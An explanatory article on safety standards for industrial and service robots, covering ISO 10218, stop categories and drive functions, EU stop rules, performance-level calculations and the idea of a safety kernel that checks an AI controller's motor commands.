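# Safety standards for collaborative and service robots: stop functions, protective separation and the assessment of safety kernels for AI controllers

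## Which robots and which standards are involved

Robot safety standards set out how to build, install and test a robot so that it does not injure people nearby. Committees of manufacturers, installers, test laboratories and safety authorities write them, mostly under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO cannot require anyone to follow them, but EU law gives some of them considerable weight.

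Robot safety standards developed around the factory arm. The American engineer George Devol filed a patent for a programmable arm in 1954. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a short history and summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the arm was exhibited in 1961 as the Unimate, and practical use began when General Motors installed it in a die-casting plant. Fences usually kept people safe from such machines, but a fence is little use around a robot that delivers meals or shares an aisle with warehouse staff. Those robots now sell in large numbers. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, up 24% in a year, in a release published as LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

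### Kinds of robot

ISO classifies robots primarily by their intended use and secondarily by how they are built. The draft revision of its *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy that travels, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here means only that the machine can do its intended task from its own state and sensor readings, without human intervention.

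An industrial robot is an arm, or something like one, that users can reprogram for different jobs, that moves in three or more axes and that works in an industrial environment. The last condition matters most. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the first of the two parts of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public has restricted access or would not reasonably be expected to be present. This includes laboratories and warehouses as well as factories. The people there are working adults whom an employer can train and instruct.

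A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, in personal or professional use, such as cleaning floors, guiding visitors, cooking or inspecting pipes. Children, visitors and people with no training may be standing next to it. Medical robots are a separate class with their own rules.

A mobile robot is one that travels under its own control, and it can be industrial, service or medical depending on its use. In ISO 10218-1, the term means only a moving platform with an arm on it, which the draft vocabulary calls a mobile manipulator. The federation classifies robots differently in its sales statistics. Its largest group of professional service robots is transport and logistics, with 117,500 units or 47% of the total, while ISO treats warehousing and logistics as industrial environments. A cart in a closed warehouse can therefore be a service robot in the sales figures and an industrial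 one for safety purposes.

### Why the application is collaborative and the robot is not

Small robot arms that work beside people are widely sold as "collaborative robots" or "cobots". The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 uses neither "collaborative robot" nor "collaborative operation". The committee explains in the introduction that this is because only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative.

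ISO distinguishes between a robot, a robot system and a robot application. The robot is the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. A robot system also includes a gripper or other tool, and a robot application adds the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. The robot by itself is an incomplete machine because its tool and location are not yet known. A light, slow arm that may be harmless when handing over sponges becomes dangerous with a knife in its gripper. Added equipment can also reduce the danger. According to a committee member's account in ELE Times, any robot can be used in a collaborative application with the right external equipment, such as a laser scanner that detects people.

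ISO defines a collaborative task as a part of the robot's sequence in which the operator and the robot application are both inside the same safeguarded space. An application counts as collaborative if it contains at least one such task, even if the robot works alone the rest of the time.

In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the committee, adds one more stage, the robot cell. An application becomes a cell once it has safeguards that protect people. These can be scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions, so a cell does not need a fence. Whoever puts the installation together is responsible for the duties at this stage. This is often a specialist firm, called an integrator, but a factory that buys and installs an arm itself has the same duties, which many such buyers do not realise.

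The American edition, R15.06-2025, followed the change of wording and replaced "cobot" with "collaborative application", as van der Hoeven (2025) reported in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*. Some ISO documents still use the older wording. ISO's 2016 specification on the subject is still titled *Collaborative robots*, and its draft vocabulary of December 2025 still defines collaboration as work by "purposely designed robots" and a person in the same space.

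### Three layers of standards, and an order of measures

Machine safety standards come in three layers, which the committees label A, B and C.

Type-A standards set out general principles for all machinery, and the central one is ISO 12100. Type-B standards cover techniques that many machines share. For example, ISO 13849-1 grades how reliably the safety-related parts of a control system work, and ISO 13855 gives the method for calculating how far a safeguard must be from a hazard, based on how fast people approach and how long the machine takes to stop. Type-C standards, such as ISO 10218, give the rules for one kind of machine. Where a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C rule takes precedence for machines built to that type-C standard.

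ISO 10218-1 incorporates ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1 and about two dozen other documents by reference, so some or all of their content becomes part of its own requirements. This means the robot committee doesn't have to write its own rules for emergency stops or reliability calculations. Most of the references are dated, so only the cited edition applies. A new edition of ISO 13849-1 would not by itself change what ISO 10218-1 requires of a robot maker.

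ISO 12100 also sets the order in which a designer deals with risk. The designer first assesses the risk by listing the hazards in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimating how badly and how probably each could hurt someone. The designer then removes or reduces hazards through the design itself, for example with a lighter arm, rounded edges or weaker motors. Safeguards, such as a guard or a scanner that stops the machine, address the risk that remains. Warnings, markings and instructions come last and deal only with the risk left after that. The scope of ISO 10218-1 lists its requirements in the same order.

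A motor too weak to crush a hand still cannot crush one if a sensor breaks. A scanner protects people only while the scanner, its wiring and the brakes all work. A warning sign works only if people read it, believe it and remember it, even when they are tired. A manufacturer therefore cannot replace an available safeguard with a warning in the manual.

### Safety functions

Most of the engineering in robot safety concerns the middle step, and its basic unit is the safety function, which is a function of a machine whose failure could increase the risk to people. Examples include stopping when someone enters a zone, holding the arm below a set speed, and preventing a restart until a person has pressed reset. Picking the right box off a shelf is not a safety function, because failing at it usually only causes a delay. According to Nelson Shea, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required just a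 few safety functions, and the 2025 edition requires more than 20.

Engineers keep these functions separate from the ordinary control software, which plans and carries out the robot's work. The main reason is that if one program both steers the arm and decides when to stop it, a single fault can send the arm towards a person and disable the stop at the same time. Ordinary control software is also large and changes whenever the job changes. A function that only compares a measured speed with a limit is small enough for an assessor to examine completely, and it can stay the same when the software around it is rewritten. Designers must also show how reliable a safety function is and how it detects its own faults, which few could do for a whole robot program.

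ISO allows the functions that make a collaborative task possible to be in the robot, in an external protective device or partly in each, so separating them from the ordinary software does not require a separate box. The stop must not depend on that software, because it has to work when the software has crashed, frozen or issued a wrong command.

That separation matters more when the ordinary control is a learned model. For example, a warehouse robot with a wheeled base and one arm might fetch goods using a vision-language-action model as its AI controller. The model turns camera images and spoken instructions into motions. When asked to bring the blue crate, it produces a stream of commands for the wheels and joints that no programmer wrote or could fully list in advance. Telling the model to keep clear of people may well improve its behavior, but that is still ordinary control, because the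 protection fails whenever the model does. One proposed remedy is a safety kernel, a small program between the model and the motors that every command must pass through. The kernel can refuse a command, change it or replace it with a fallback motion that engineers have verified in advance, usually braking to a stop. The hope is that assessors could then examine the kernel without having to examine the model. It is harder to establish whether a kernel can qualify as a safety function under standards written with scanners and relays in mind.

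### The main standards in December 2026

Several of the standards that matter for this warehouse robot are still drafts. ISO documents pass through a working draft, a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft before publication.

Both parts of ISO 10218 are finished. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers applications and cells and took over most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification on collaborative applications. In November 2026, *AMT/10*, from the British standards body BSI, still listed that specification as published. A successor on how much contact the human body can tolerate has been under way since June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards body DIN.

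In June 2026, the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, was still awaiting replacement. The revised text, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final-draft stage in July 2025, and ISO still listed it at that stage. A webinar notice from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", which is weak evidence of publication during 2026. The notice also names UL 3300 as a North American requirement for service robots.

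| Standard | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | The industrial robot itself, as an incomplete machine | Published February 2025; 2011 edition withdrawn |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Industrial robot applications and cells | Published February 2025; 2011 edition withdrawn |
| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Collaborative industrial robot systems | Current, under revision; most requirements now also in ISO 10218-2 |
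| ISO 13482 | Service robots, personal and commercial | 2014 edition current in June 2026, with the revision at final draft; a 2026 edition is probable but unconfirmed |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots, outside public zones | Revision at the draft international standard stage in 2026 |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, such as those on two legs | Committee draft in June 2026; not yet a standard |
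| UL 3300 | Service robots in North America | In use for certification, according to Intertek |

The warehouse robot fits none of these rows neatly. Its arm falls under ISO 10218, but neither part of that standard covers the hazards of travel when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Its base might fall under ISO 3691-4, whose draft revision, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2026), counts autonomous mobile robots as driverless trucks, though a base built to carry an arm is not a typical truck. The nearest match is ISO 26058-1, a planned type-C standard for industrial mobile robots, which is still a working draft. The United States is further along. The third and last part of R15.08, the US series for such robots, came out in September 2026, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

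If the same machine is moved from the warehouse to a hotel lobby, ISO 13482 applies instead, because ISO 10218 and ISO 3691-4 both exclude places open to the public. The motors, the model and the possible injuries are the same in both settings. If the arm is mounted on two legs instead of wheels and returned to the warehouse, the relevant document is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, because a robot that needs power to stay upright may fall over when someone cuts the power.

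ISO has started to address the gaps between these documents. Its draft type-B standard 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots, but excludes the robots that ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 already cover. Until such standards exist, the maker of a wheeled robot with an arm has to start from the general principles of ISO 12100, assess the risks of the whole machine and apply the relevant parts of each type-C standard.

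## How a robot is stopped safely

A moving robot arm cannot stop instantly. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power, and brakes or friction bring the arm to rest. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm to a standstill before the power is cut. A category 2 stop slows the arm the same way but keeps the power on so that the arm holds its position.

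A higher stop category number does not mean a safer stop. Cutting power to an arm prevents faulty software from driving it, but also prevents the arm from using its motors to brake or hold up a load.

### Stop functions in the drive

Each motor gets its current from an electronic unit called a drive. Another standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines the safety functions that a drive can offer, and four of them carry out the stop categories. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) explains how these four functions work. The report comes from the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, which tests and certifies such equipment.

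| Drive function | Stop category | Power | Brakes | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | 0 | Off at once | The motor coasts unless a mechanical brake engages | Not monitored |
| Safe stop 1 (SS1) | 1 | On during braking, then off | The motor slows the arm, and a mechanical brake then holds it | Not monitored once the power is off |
| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | 2 | On throughout | The motor slows the arm and then holds it | Monitored after the stop |
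| Safe operating stop (SOS) | The end state of category 2 | On | The motor resists outside forces | Monitored, with power cut if the arm moves too far |

Safe torque off withholds the current that makes the motor turn. The drive produces this current by rapidly switching power transistors on and off, and it can block the pulses that trigger them. A contactor, a heavy-duty relay, can also cut the current by breaking the line to the drive or the motor. Neither method actively slows the motor, so robot arms usually have brakes that are held open by electric current and closed by springs when power is lost.

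Safe stop 1 relies on the drive to slow the motor, which a faulty drive may fail to do. In the timed version, SS1-t, the drive starts braking and the power is cut after a fixed delay. Nothing monitors the braking, so the motor could keep running or even speed up until the delay ends. The monitored version, SS1-r, compares the motor's deceleration with set limits and switches to safe torque off as soon as it falls outside them. Werner and colleagues call this version essential for a sugar centrifuge, because the drum weighs tons and could break loose if a fault made it accelerate.

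A guide to industrial robots from DGUV, the insurance body, is less strict about the timed version. The guide is based on the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. Its reasoning is that the drive's electronics brake the arm all day in production, so a fault would normally have shown up there first, though the electronics could still fail at the moment of a stop. This argument is reasonable for an arm that brakes hard all day, but weaker for one that rarely brakes hard.

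Safe stop 2 comes in the same versions, with the same weakness, and ends in a safe operating stop. The motor stays powered to hold its position, and a safety function checks that it stays there. Machine-tool operators need this when they measure a part halfway through machining, because cutting the power would lose the exact position. It also lets a robot carry on from where it stopped.

### Who or what starts a stop

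Robot standards also distinguish stops by purpose. ISO 10218-1 (*Robotics*, 2025) has clauses on the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. It covers monitored standstill separately, as a safety function that applies once the robot is still.

| Function | Started by | Stop category | To restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person who sees danger | 0 or 1 | Release the button, then give a separate start command |
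| Protective stop | A safeguard, such as a scanner or door switch | 0 or 1, or 2 if a safety function monitors the standstill | Clear the space, then reset by hand, or automatically if this creates no hazard |
| Normal stop | A person, for example at the end of a shift | 0 or 1, because EU law requires the power to go off afterwards | Give a start command |
| Monitored standstill | The control system, once the robot is still | Follows a category 2 stop | Motion can resume from the same position once the reason for the stop has gone |

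An emergency stop ends dangerous motion but does not make the machine electrically safe. BG RCI (2024), the German accident insurer for the chemical and raw materials industries, distinguishes *Not-Halt*, the emergency stop, from *Not-Aus*, switching off the electricity in an emergency. An electrician who presses the emergency stop button and then opens the drive can still get a shock, because neither pulse blocking nor an ordinary contactor isolates the circuit.

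The normal stop is new in the 2025 edition. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, gives two reasons for adding it in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. First, EU law already required machines to have a control for normal stopping, and the robot standard now includes a matching safety function. This function should stop the robot safely, for example without letting it drop its load. Second, the committee wanted to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Workers who have no other convenient way to stop a robot will press the emergency stop at the end of every shift. If this triggers a category 0 stop, the mechanical brakes have to stop the moving arm each time, and the wear makes them less reliable in a real emergency.

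Restarting needs as much care as stopping, because someone may still be beside the robot. After a stop, a restart interlock keeps the robot still until the interlock is reset. The reset should only permit motion, not start it. If a scanner covers the whole space, the robot can safely reset itself and resume when the person leaves. But if someone can walk through a light curtain and stand undetected behind it, a person outside has to check the space and press reset.

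*Safety-rated Stop Function*, a manual from the Korean robot maker Doosan Robotics, describes a third arrangement, in which a worker can resume the job after a protective stop by pushing the arm. This works only if the arm's tool is in a zone set up for collaborative work and someone has enabled the feature.

### The stop rules in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. Section 1.2.4 of its Annex III contains the rules on stopping for machines in general, including robots.

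For a normal stop, the machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete standstill. Each workstation also needs a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards there. Stop controls take priority over start controls, and the machine must cut power to its motors once the dangerous motion has ended. The legal basis for a category 2 stop is the regulation's provision for an operational stop, which lets the power stay on if the work requires it, provided the machine monitors and maintains the standstill.

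Emergency stop devices must be easy to see and quick to reach. They must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. Pressing the device must always give a stop command that lasts until someone deliberately releases the device. Releasing it must not restart the machine. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode. The regulation exempts machines that workers hold or guide by hand, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

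"As quickly as possible" leaves room for judgement. According to DGUV, a category 0 stop with mechanical brakes can be fast but wears the brakes, while a category 1 stop avoids this wear but depends on electronics that are not normally suited to safety functions. The manufacturer chooses between them based on its risk assessment.

When several machines work together, the stop controls must also stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as a conveyor pushing crates towards a stopped robot.

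The regulation also makes emergency stops "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and presses the button in time, which a person whose arm is pinned may be unable to do. A manufacturer therefore cannot replace the scanner with more emergency stop buttons. Likewise, the robot standard's default reliability requirement is lower for the emergency stop than for the protective stop.

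### One protective stop, from scanner to brake

Suppose someone steps into the path of the warehouse robot while its arm is swinging towards a shelf. The times below are round figures for illustration, since real times depend on the equipment.

A laser scanner on the base sweeps the floor and detects a leg inside its protective zone. Detection takes about 80 milliseconds because the scanner waits for more than one sweep to confirm that the object is not a speck of dust. It then switches off two output signals that stay on as long as the zone is clear. A cut cable therefore has the same effect as a person in the zone. Emergency stop buttons use the same principle, and DGUV notes that unplugging a robot's hand-held control panel stops the whole system unless someone has fitted a bypass. A short circuit is harder to detect because it can keep a signal on when it should be off, so the scanner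 uses two signals and the equipment monitors them for a mismatch.

The signals go to a safety controller, which takes perhaps 20 milliseconds to process them. Usually, two processors evaluate the inputs separately and compare their results. Either one can trigger the stop, so a single failed processor cannot prevent it, and a disagreement between them also stops the robot. Feedback from the switching devices shows whether they have opened, so a contactor that has welded shut can be detected before a second fault makes it dangerous.

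The drives receive the stop command about 10 milliseconds later and begin a category 1 stop. Braking takes by far the longest, say 400 milliseconds. If the drives have SS1-r and one of them fails to slow its motor, the monitoring cuts the power early. With SS1-t, the motor could keep turning until the timer runs out.

Once the arm is still, the power goes off and the springs close the brakes. The whole sequence takes about half a second. The person keeps walking during that time, so the distance between the scanner zone and the robot has to allow for it.

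If the brake is worn, a robot's arm can keep sinking after the power is cut, even when two processors control the stop. Werner and colleagues point out that ISO 13849-1, the standard for grading safety controls, normally covers the chain only as far as the device that switches the power, which leaves out the motor and brake. Where gravity or another outside force could move the machine, the designer has to include both in the analysis and may need to add a second brake.

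Braking time also varies much more than reaction time. It depends on the load, the speed and how far the arm is stretched out. In a category 0 stop, it also depends on the temperature, wear and dirtiness of the brakes. An example chart in the DGUV guide shows stopping times of less than a second for a robot's main axis at full reach. Robot makers have to publish such figures, but they are only guide values, and the integrator has to check them on the installed robot.

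### Stop commands from an AI controller or an app

The AI controller in the warehouse robot may also detect the person and command a stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that can detect people entering the robot's working area and are designed to stop the robot in response. The company adds that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

A designer who relied on the model's stop command to protect people would in effect be using it as a safety function, and would have to show that it was reliable enough, including how rarely the model misses a person and how the robot would detect a miss. The command also passes through the ordinary control software, on which a safety function must not depend. According to DGUV, even conventional task programs do not normally meet the requirements and need an independent two-channel protection system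 above them.

The model's stop is still useful. A robot that slows down early because its model detects someone approaching will trigger fewer protective stops, and it may avoid accidents involving things the scanner cannot detect, such as an arm reaching in above the scanner's beam. But the designer has to assume that the model's stop may fail, and the AI controller must not be able to cancel a stop that a safety function has ordered. The European Union's regulation requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. It also forbids changes to safety settings that could create a hazard, including changes the machine itself makes while learning.

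A stop button in a phone app does not qualify as an emergency stop, which must be visible and available at all times, because the phone may be locked, out of battery or in someone else's pocket. The app may also lose its connection. An ordinary app sends a message only when someone presses the button, so if that message is lost, the robot keeps moving.

A wireless control panel can have a proper emergency stop. DGUV says that such panels must have a fully effective one, in red on yellow. ISO refers to a separate standard, IEC 62745, for wireless controls. One solution is for the panel to send a continuous signal and the robot to stop when it no longer receives it. An app can be a convenient way to pause the robot, as long as the robot also has stop controls that meet the standard.

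### When stopping is itself hazardous

A robot that holds a crate with suction may drop it when the power goes off. The European Union's regulation requires that no moving part or held object fall or fly off, even after a power failure. The designer might therefore choose a gripper held closed by springs, or keep the vacuum pump running after the arm's motors have stopped. Werner and colleagues assume in their circuit examples that a machine without power is safe, and a raised load is the main exception. A motor can hold the load in a safe operating stop, but if people can stand underneath, further measures such as an extra brake may be necessary.

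A stop can also leave someone trapped between the arm and a shelf. The brakes that keep the arm from falling also hold it against the person, and restarting it could make the injury worse. The regulation requires the instructions to explain how to free a trapped person immediately and gently, and ISO 10218-1 has a clause on moving the robot without drive power. The rescuer may have to release a brake by hand and possibly support the arm's weight. Cutting power to a two-legged robot may make it fall.

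### When a robot loses its permission to act

Stop functions deal with danger, but a robot may also have to break off a task when nobody is in danger and nothing has failed, for example because its operator has revoked the AI controller's permission to continue. Two articles published in November 2026 discuss what should happen in such cases.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that stopping a robot at an arbitrary point in a physical action can create new risks. If the warehouse robot has pulled a crate halfway off a shelf, freezing leaves the crate hanging over the aisle. Engineers should therefore approve an exit for each stage of the action in advance, such as putting the crate back, setting it down or holding still. Some plants already have such exits in their safety functions or in PackML and ISA-88, standards for organising the operation of packaging machines and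 batch processes. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking that these exits cover every case by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, address the earlier decision of whether to give a medical robot permission to act. They propose that its authority should depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt the action, reverse or treat its effects, and limit the consequences. For example, if a robot that repositions patients fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict its use, have it redesigned or refuse permission, however competent it is in normal operation. The proposal is conceptual, and Liu and Liu say it still needs testing.

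The two approaches work well together, since the robot should perhaps not start a task that has no acceptable exit partway through. But if the exit involves further movement, something has to control that movement. If the operator has withdrawn permission because the AI controller is behaving strangely, that controller cannot be trusted to put the crate back. The robot would need a verified fallback motion, and the scanner would still have to be able to stop the robot if someone walked into the aisle.

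## How reliable a stop function must be

Any part of the chain that stops the warehouse robot can fail, from the scanner to the brakes. ISO 13849-1 therefore grades a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously and how well its design copes with faults, using performance levels (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest). The designer works out which level the risk requires and then has to show that the finished function reaches it.

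A failure is dangerous if it prevents the function from stopping the robot when needed. If the scanner fails in a way that halts the robot needlessly, work stops but nobody is at risk, so the failure does not count against the grade.

### From risk to a required level

The usual method is a risk graph, which combines how serious an injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could realistically get out of the way. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, defines an injury as serious if it is normally irreversible or fatal. Exposure is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, and long if they spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there.

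| Injury | Exposure | Required level if avoidance is possible | Required level if avoidance is scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare and short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare and short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

The warehouse robot's arm could crush someone's hand against a shelf, and staff walk past every few minutes. If the arm moves slowly in an open aisle, staff can step back, so its protective stop needs PL d. If it moves fast or could pin them in a corner, the risk graph gives PL e.

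The designer has to assess the risk as if the safety function did not exist, but may count independent measures such as a fixed guard. Avoiding the hazard must also be physically possible without help from the control system. DGUV gives the example of two rollers that normally turn away from the operator's hand. A control fault could reverse them so that they pull the hand in, and the designer has to assume that this might happen.

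ISO 10218-2 refers to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, which gives more guidance on whether people can avoid a hazard. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers must assume that avoidance is scarcely possible if the danger arises too quickly, if there is no room to escape or if people cannot perceive it. An unskilled operator or a complicated machine justifies that assumption only in combination with other unfavourable factors. Designers may lower the required level by one step if they can show that a hazardous event is improbable. They must now justify this in writing, though the standard no longer explains how to estimate the probability.

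The method is crude, because a different answer on exposure or avoidance changes the result by one level and a different answer on severity changes it by two. Two competent designers could therefore arrive at different levels for the same robot. This is a good reason for a committee to set the levels for a whole type of machine, as ISO 10218 does. The risk graph is meant for cases where no such standard applies.

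### What the levels mean in numbers

Each level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The IEC 61508 family of standards uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead, and robot makers can use either system.

| PL | PFH | SIL | Average time to a dangerous failure at the highest permitted PFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | About 1 year |
| b | 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | About 11 years |
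| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ | 1 | About 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | About 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | About 1,140 years |

The times in the last column assume continuous operation. They are averages over many machines, and no single robot will run for 114 years. For a fleet of 1,000 robots in continuous use, a PFH of 10⁻⁶ means almost nine dangerous failures a year, and 10⁻⁷ means slightly less than one. Such a failure injures someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone has noticed the fault. In a busy aisle that could be within minutes, so the design also has to detect faults.

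### What a performance level rests on

The PFH that a designer can claim depends on the structure of the control system, the reliability of its components, the quality of its self-tests and its protection against faults that disable several parts at once.

ISO 13849-1 sorts structures into five categories. A channel is a complete path from the sensor to the device that cuts the power.

| Category | Typical structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest possible PL |
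|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Can disable the safety function | b |
| 1 | One channel made of well-tried components | Can disable the function, but is less likely to occur | c |
| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | Can disable the function until the next test | d |
| 3 | Two channels with some fault detection | The function still works, but undetected faults can add up and disable it | e |
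| 4 | Two channels with very thorough fault detection | The function still works, even if undetected faults add up | e |

"Well-tried" means that a component has a long record in similar uses or that its maker has shown its suitability for safety. Microprocessors and other complex electronics do not qualify, so a stop function that depends on a single untested processor cannot be in category 1 and can reach PL b at most.

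**Component reliability** is the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel, or MTTFD. ISO 13849-1 calls 3 to 10 years low, 10 to 30 years medium and 30 to 100 years high. Designers may not claim more than 100 years, or 2,500 in category 4, so they cannot make up for a weak structure with good component data. This limit also keeps a single untested channel from reaching PL d. A hundred years is 876,000 hours, which gives a dangerous failure rate of about 1.1×10⁻⁶ per hour, in the range for PL c.

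**Diagnostic coverage** is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. Coverage of 60% counts as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high. After detecting a fault, the system must also make the machine safe in time. If a contactor has welded shut, the test equipment needs another way to cut the power.

In category 2, tests must also take place at least 100 times as often as people need the stop function, or at the moment they need it and fast enough to prevent harm. If ten people an hour walk into the scanner's zone, the first option requires 1,000 tests an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. A processor can easily check its memory that often, but testing a contactor means opening it, which would stop the robot each time. Timing is less critical with two channels, since both would have to fail before the stop is lost. For relays and contactors in category 3, DGUV reports a minimum of one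 test a year for PL d and one a month for PL e.

**Common-cause failures** disable both channels at once, as when a voltage surge destroys two processors that share a power supply. These failures are hard to quantify, so ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist of eight countermeasures worth 100 points in total. For example, separating the cables of the two channels earns 15 points and using different technologies earns 20. Partly implemented measures earn no points. A design in category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65 points.

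The calculations behind the standard assume that 65 points means 2% of a channel's dangerous failures have a common cause. For two channels with an MTTFD of 100 years each, this contributes 2% of 1.1×10⁻⁶, or about 2.3×10⁻⁸ per hour, which is low enough to allow PL e. If the true share were 10%, common causes alone would contribute 1.1×10⁻⁷ per hour, and the system could not reach PL e however good the tests. The grade of a two-channel system therefore depends heavily on this share, which nobody has measured for that system.

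### Faults that a failure rate does not describe

All these calculations concern random hardware faults. Relays wear out and transistors break down at unpredictable moments, but a manufacturer can observe thousands of them and estimate how often they fail. Some random faults also affect software. For example, radiation can flip a bit in a memory chip without damaging the chip. A draft of ISO 13849-2 (ISO, 2026) covers how to include the rate of these "soft errors" in the PFH.

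Systematic faults come from mistakes in specification, design, installation or maintenance. Suppose a programmer forgets that the warehouse robot can reverse, so the safety controller ignores the rear scanner. Every copy of the robot has this fault from its first day, and the stop fails every time someone stands behind a reversing robot. A second processor running the same program would also ignore the scanner. The fault doesn't change the calculated PFH, because no component has failed.

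Software faults are systematic and common. DGUV cites estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. A well-written safety program of 2,000 lines might therefore contain four to six errors. Most might be harmless. The number of errors does not translate into a failure rate, because an error has no effect until the robot meets the conditions that trigger it, and then it has the same effect every time.

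ISO 13849-1 deals with this by regulating how developers work. They first specify each safety function in writing, including what triggers it, what it must do and how quickly. They then design the software, divide it into modules and write the code under fixed programming rules. Each stage has a matching check. Developers test the modules, then the complete software on its hardware, and finally compare its behavior with the original specification. If they later change the code, they must return to the affected stage and repeat the checks that follow.

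The required effort rises with the performance level. For example, DGUV suggests that programmers working to PL c might write the specification themselves and have colleagues review it. For PL e, the project manager might write it, and someone more independent might join the review. For PL d and e, the developers should also analyse, without running the code, how data and commands flow through it. Having separate teams develop the software of two channels also helps, because they are less likely to make the same mistake.

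The 2023 edition also requires a functional safety plan that records who is responsible for each activity and how they will carry it out. DGUV notes that the edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. This leaves open how to show that a learned model is reliable enough for a safety function.

A good development process makes software errors less likely, but doesn't show that none remain. An assessor can check that the reviews and tests were done thoroughly, but nobody can calculate from this how many dangerous errors per hour the software will produce. A claim of PL d therefore combines a numerical estimate for the hardware with a judgement about the quality of the engineering.

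### A worked example

Suppose the manufacturers of the scanner, the safety controller and the drive state the following values for the protective stop:

| Part | PFH |
|---|---|
| Sensor | 1.0×10⁻⁷ |
| Logic | 0.2×10⁻⁷ |
| Drive | 0.5×10⁻⁷ |
| **Total** | **1.7×10⁻⁷** |

The designer adds the values because the stop fails if any one part fails. The total of 1.7×10⁻⁷ per hour is in the range for PL d and corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 670 years of continuous operation. The scanner accounts for almost 60% of the total. Even a perfect safety controller would reduce the total only to 1.5×10⁻⁷. To reach PL e, the designer would need a scanner with a PFH below 0.3×10⁻⁷.

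In addition to the sum, PL d depends on the design of each part. Its structure, diagnostics and protection against common-cause failures must be good enough for that level, and its developers must have followed the corresponding process. If the scanner is rated only PL c, the whole stop function is limited to PL c, whatever the total. The designer must also avoid systematic faults, such as setting a protective zone half a metre too short.

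The result also depends on which drives the designer counts. If the drive value applies to a single joint and the arm has six, the drives contribute 3.0×10⁻⁷ and the total rises to 4.2×10⁻⁷. Two more drives for the wheels bring it to 5.2×10⁻⁷. DGUV recommends counting only the drives whose movement could endanger a person at a given spot, even if the stop command goes to all of them. This is reasonable, since a motor at the far end of a production line cannot hurt someone at the near end. On a mobile robot with an arm, however, most of the motors may be close enough to hurt someone.

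### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required nearly all safety functions to meet PL d with a category 3 structure, or the equivalent SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, which means that the function still works after one fault. The new edition keeps these options. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), it also lets robot makers use PL d or SIL 2 with a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) below 4.43×10⁻⁷, which makes category 2 possible.

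The new limit is less than half the highest PFH that PL d normally permits. Manufacturers can therefore use a simpler structure if they achieve a lower PFH. If the limit applied to the whole chain in the worked example, the stop would pass with six drives (4.2×10⁻⁷) but fail with eight (5.2×10⁻⁷), and the designer would then have to use a category 3 structure.

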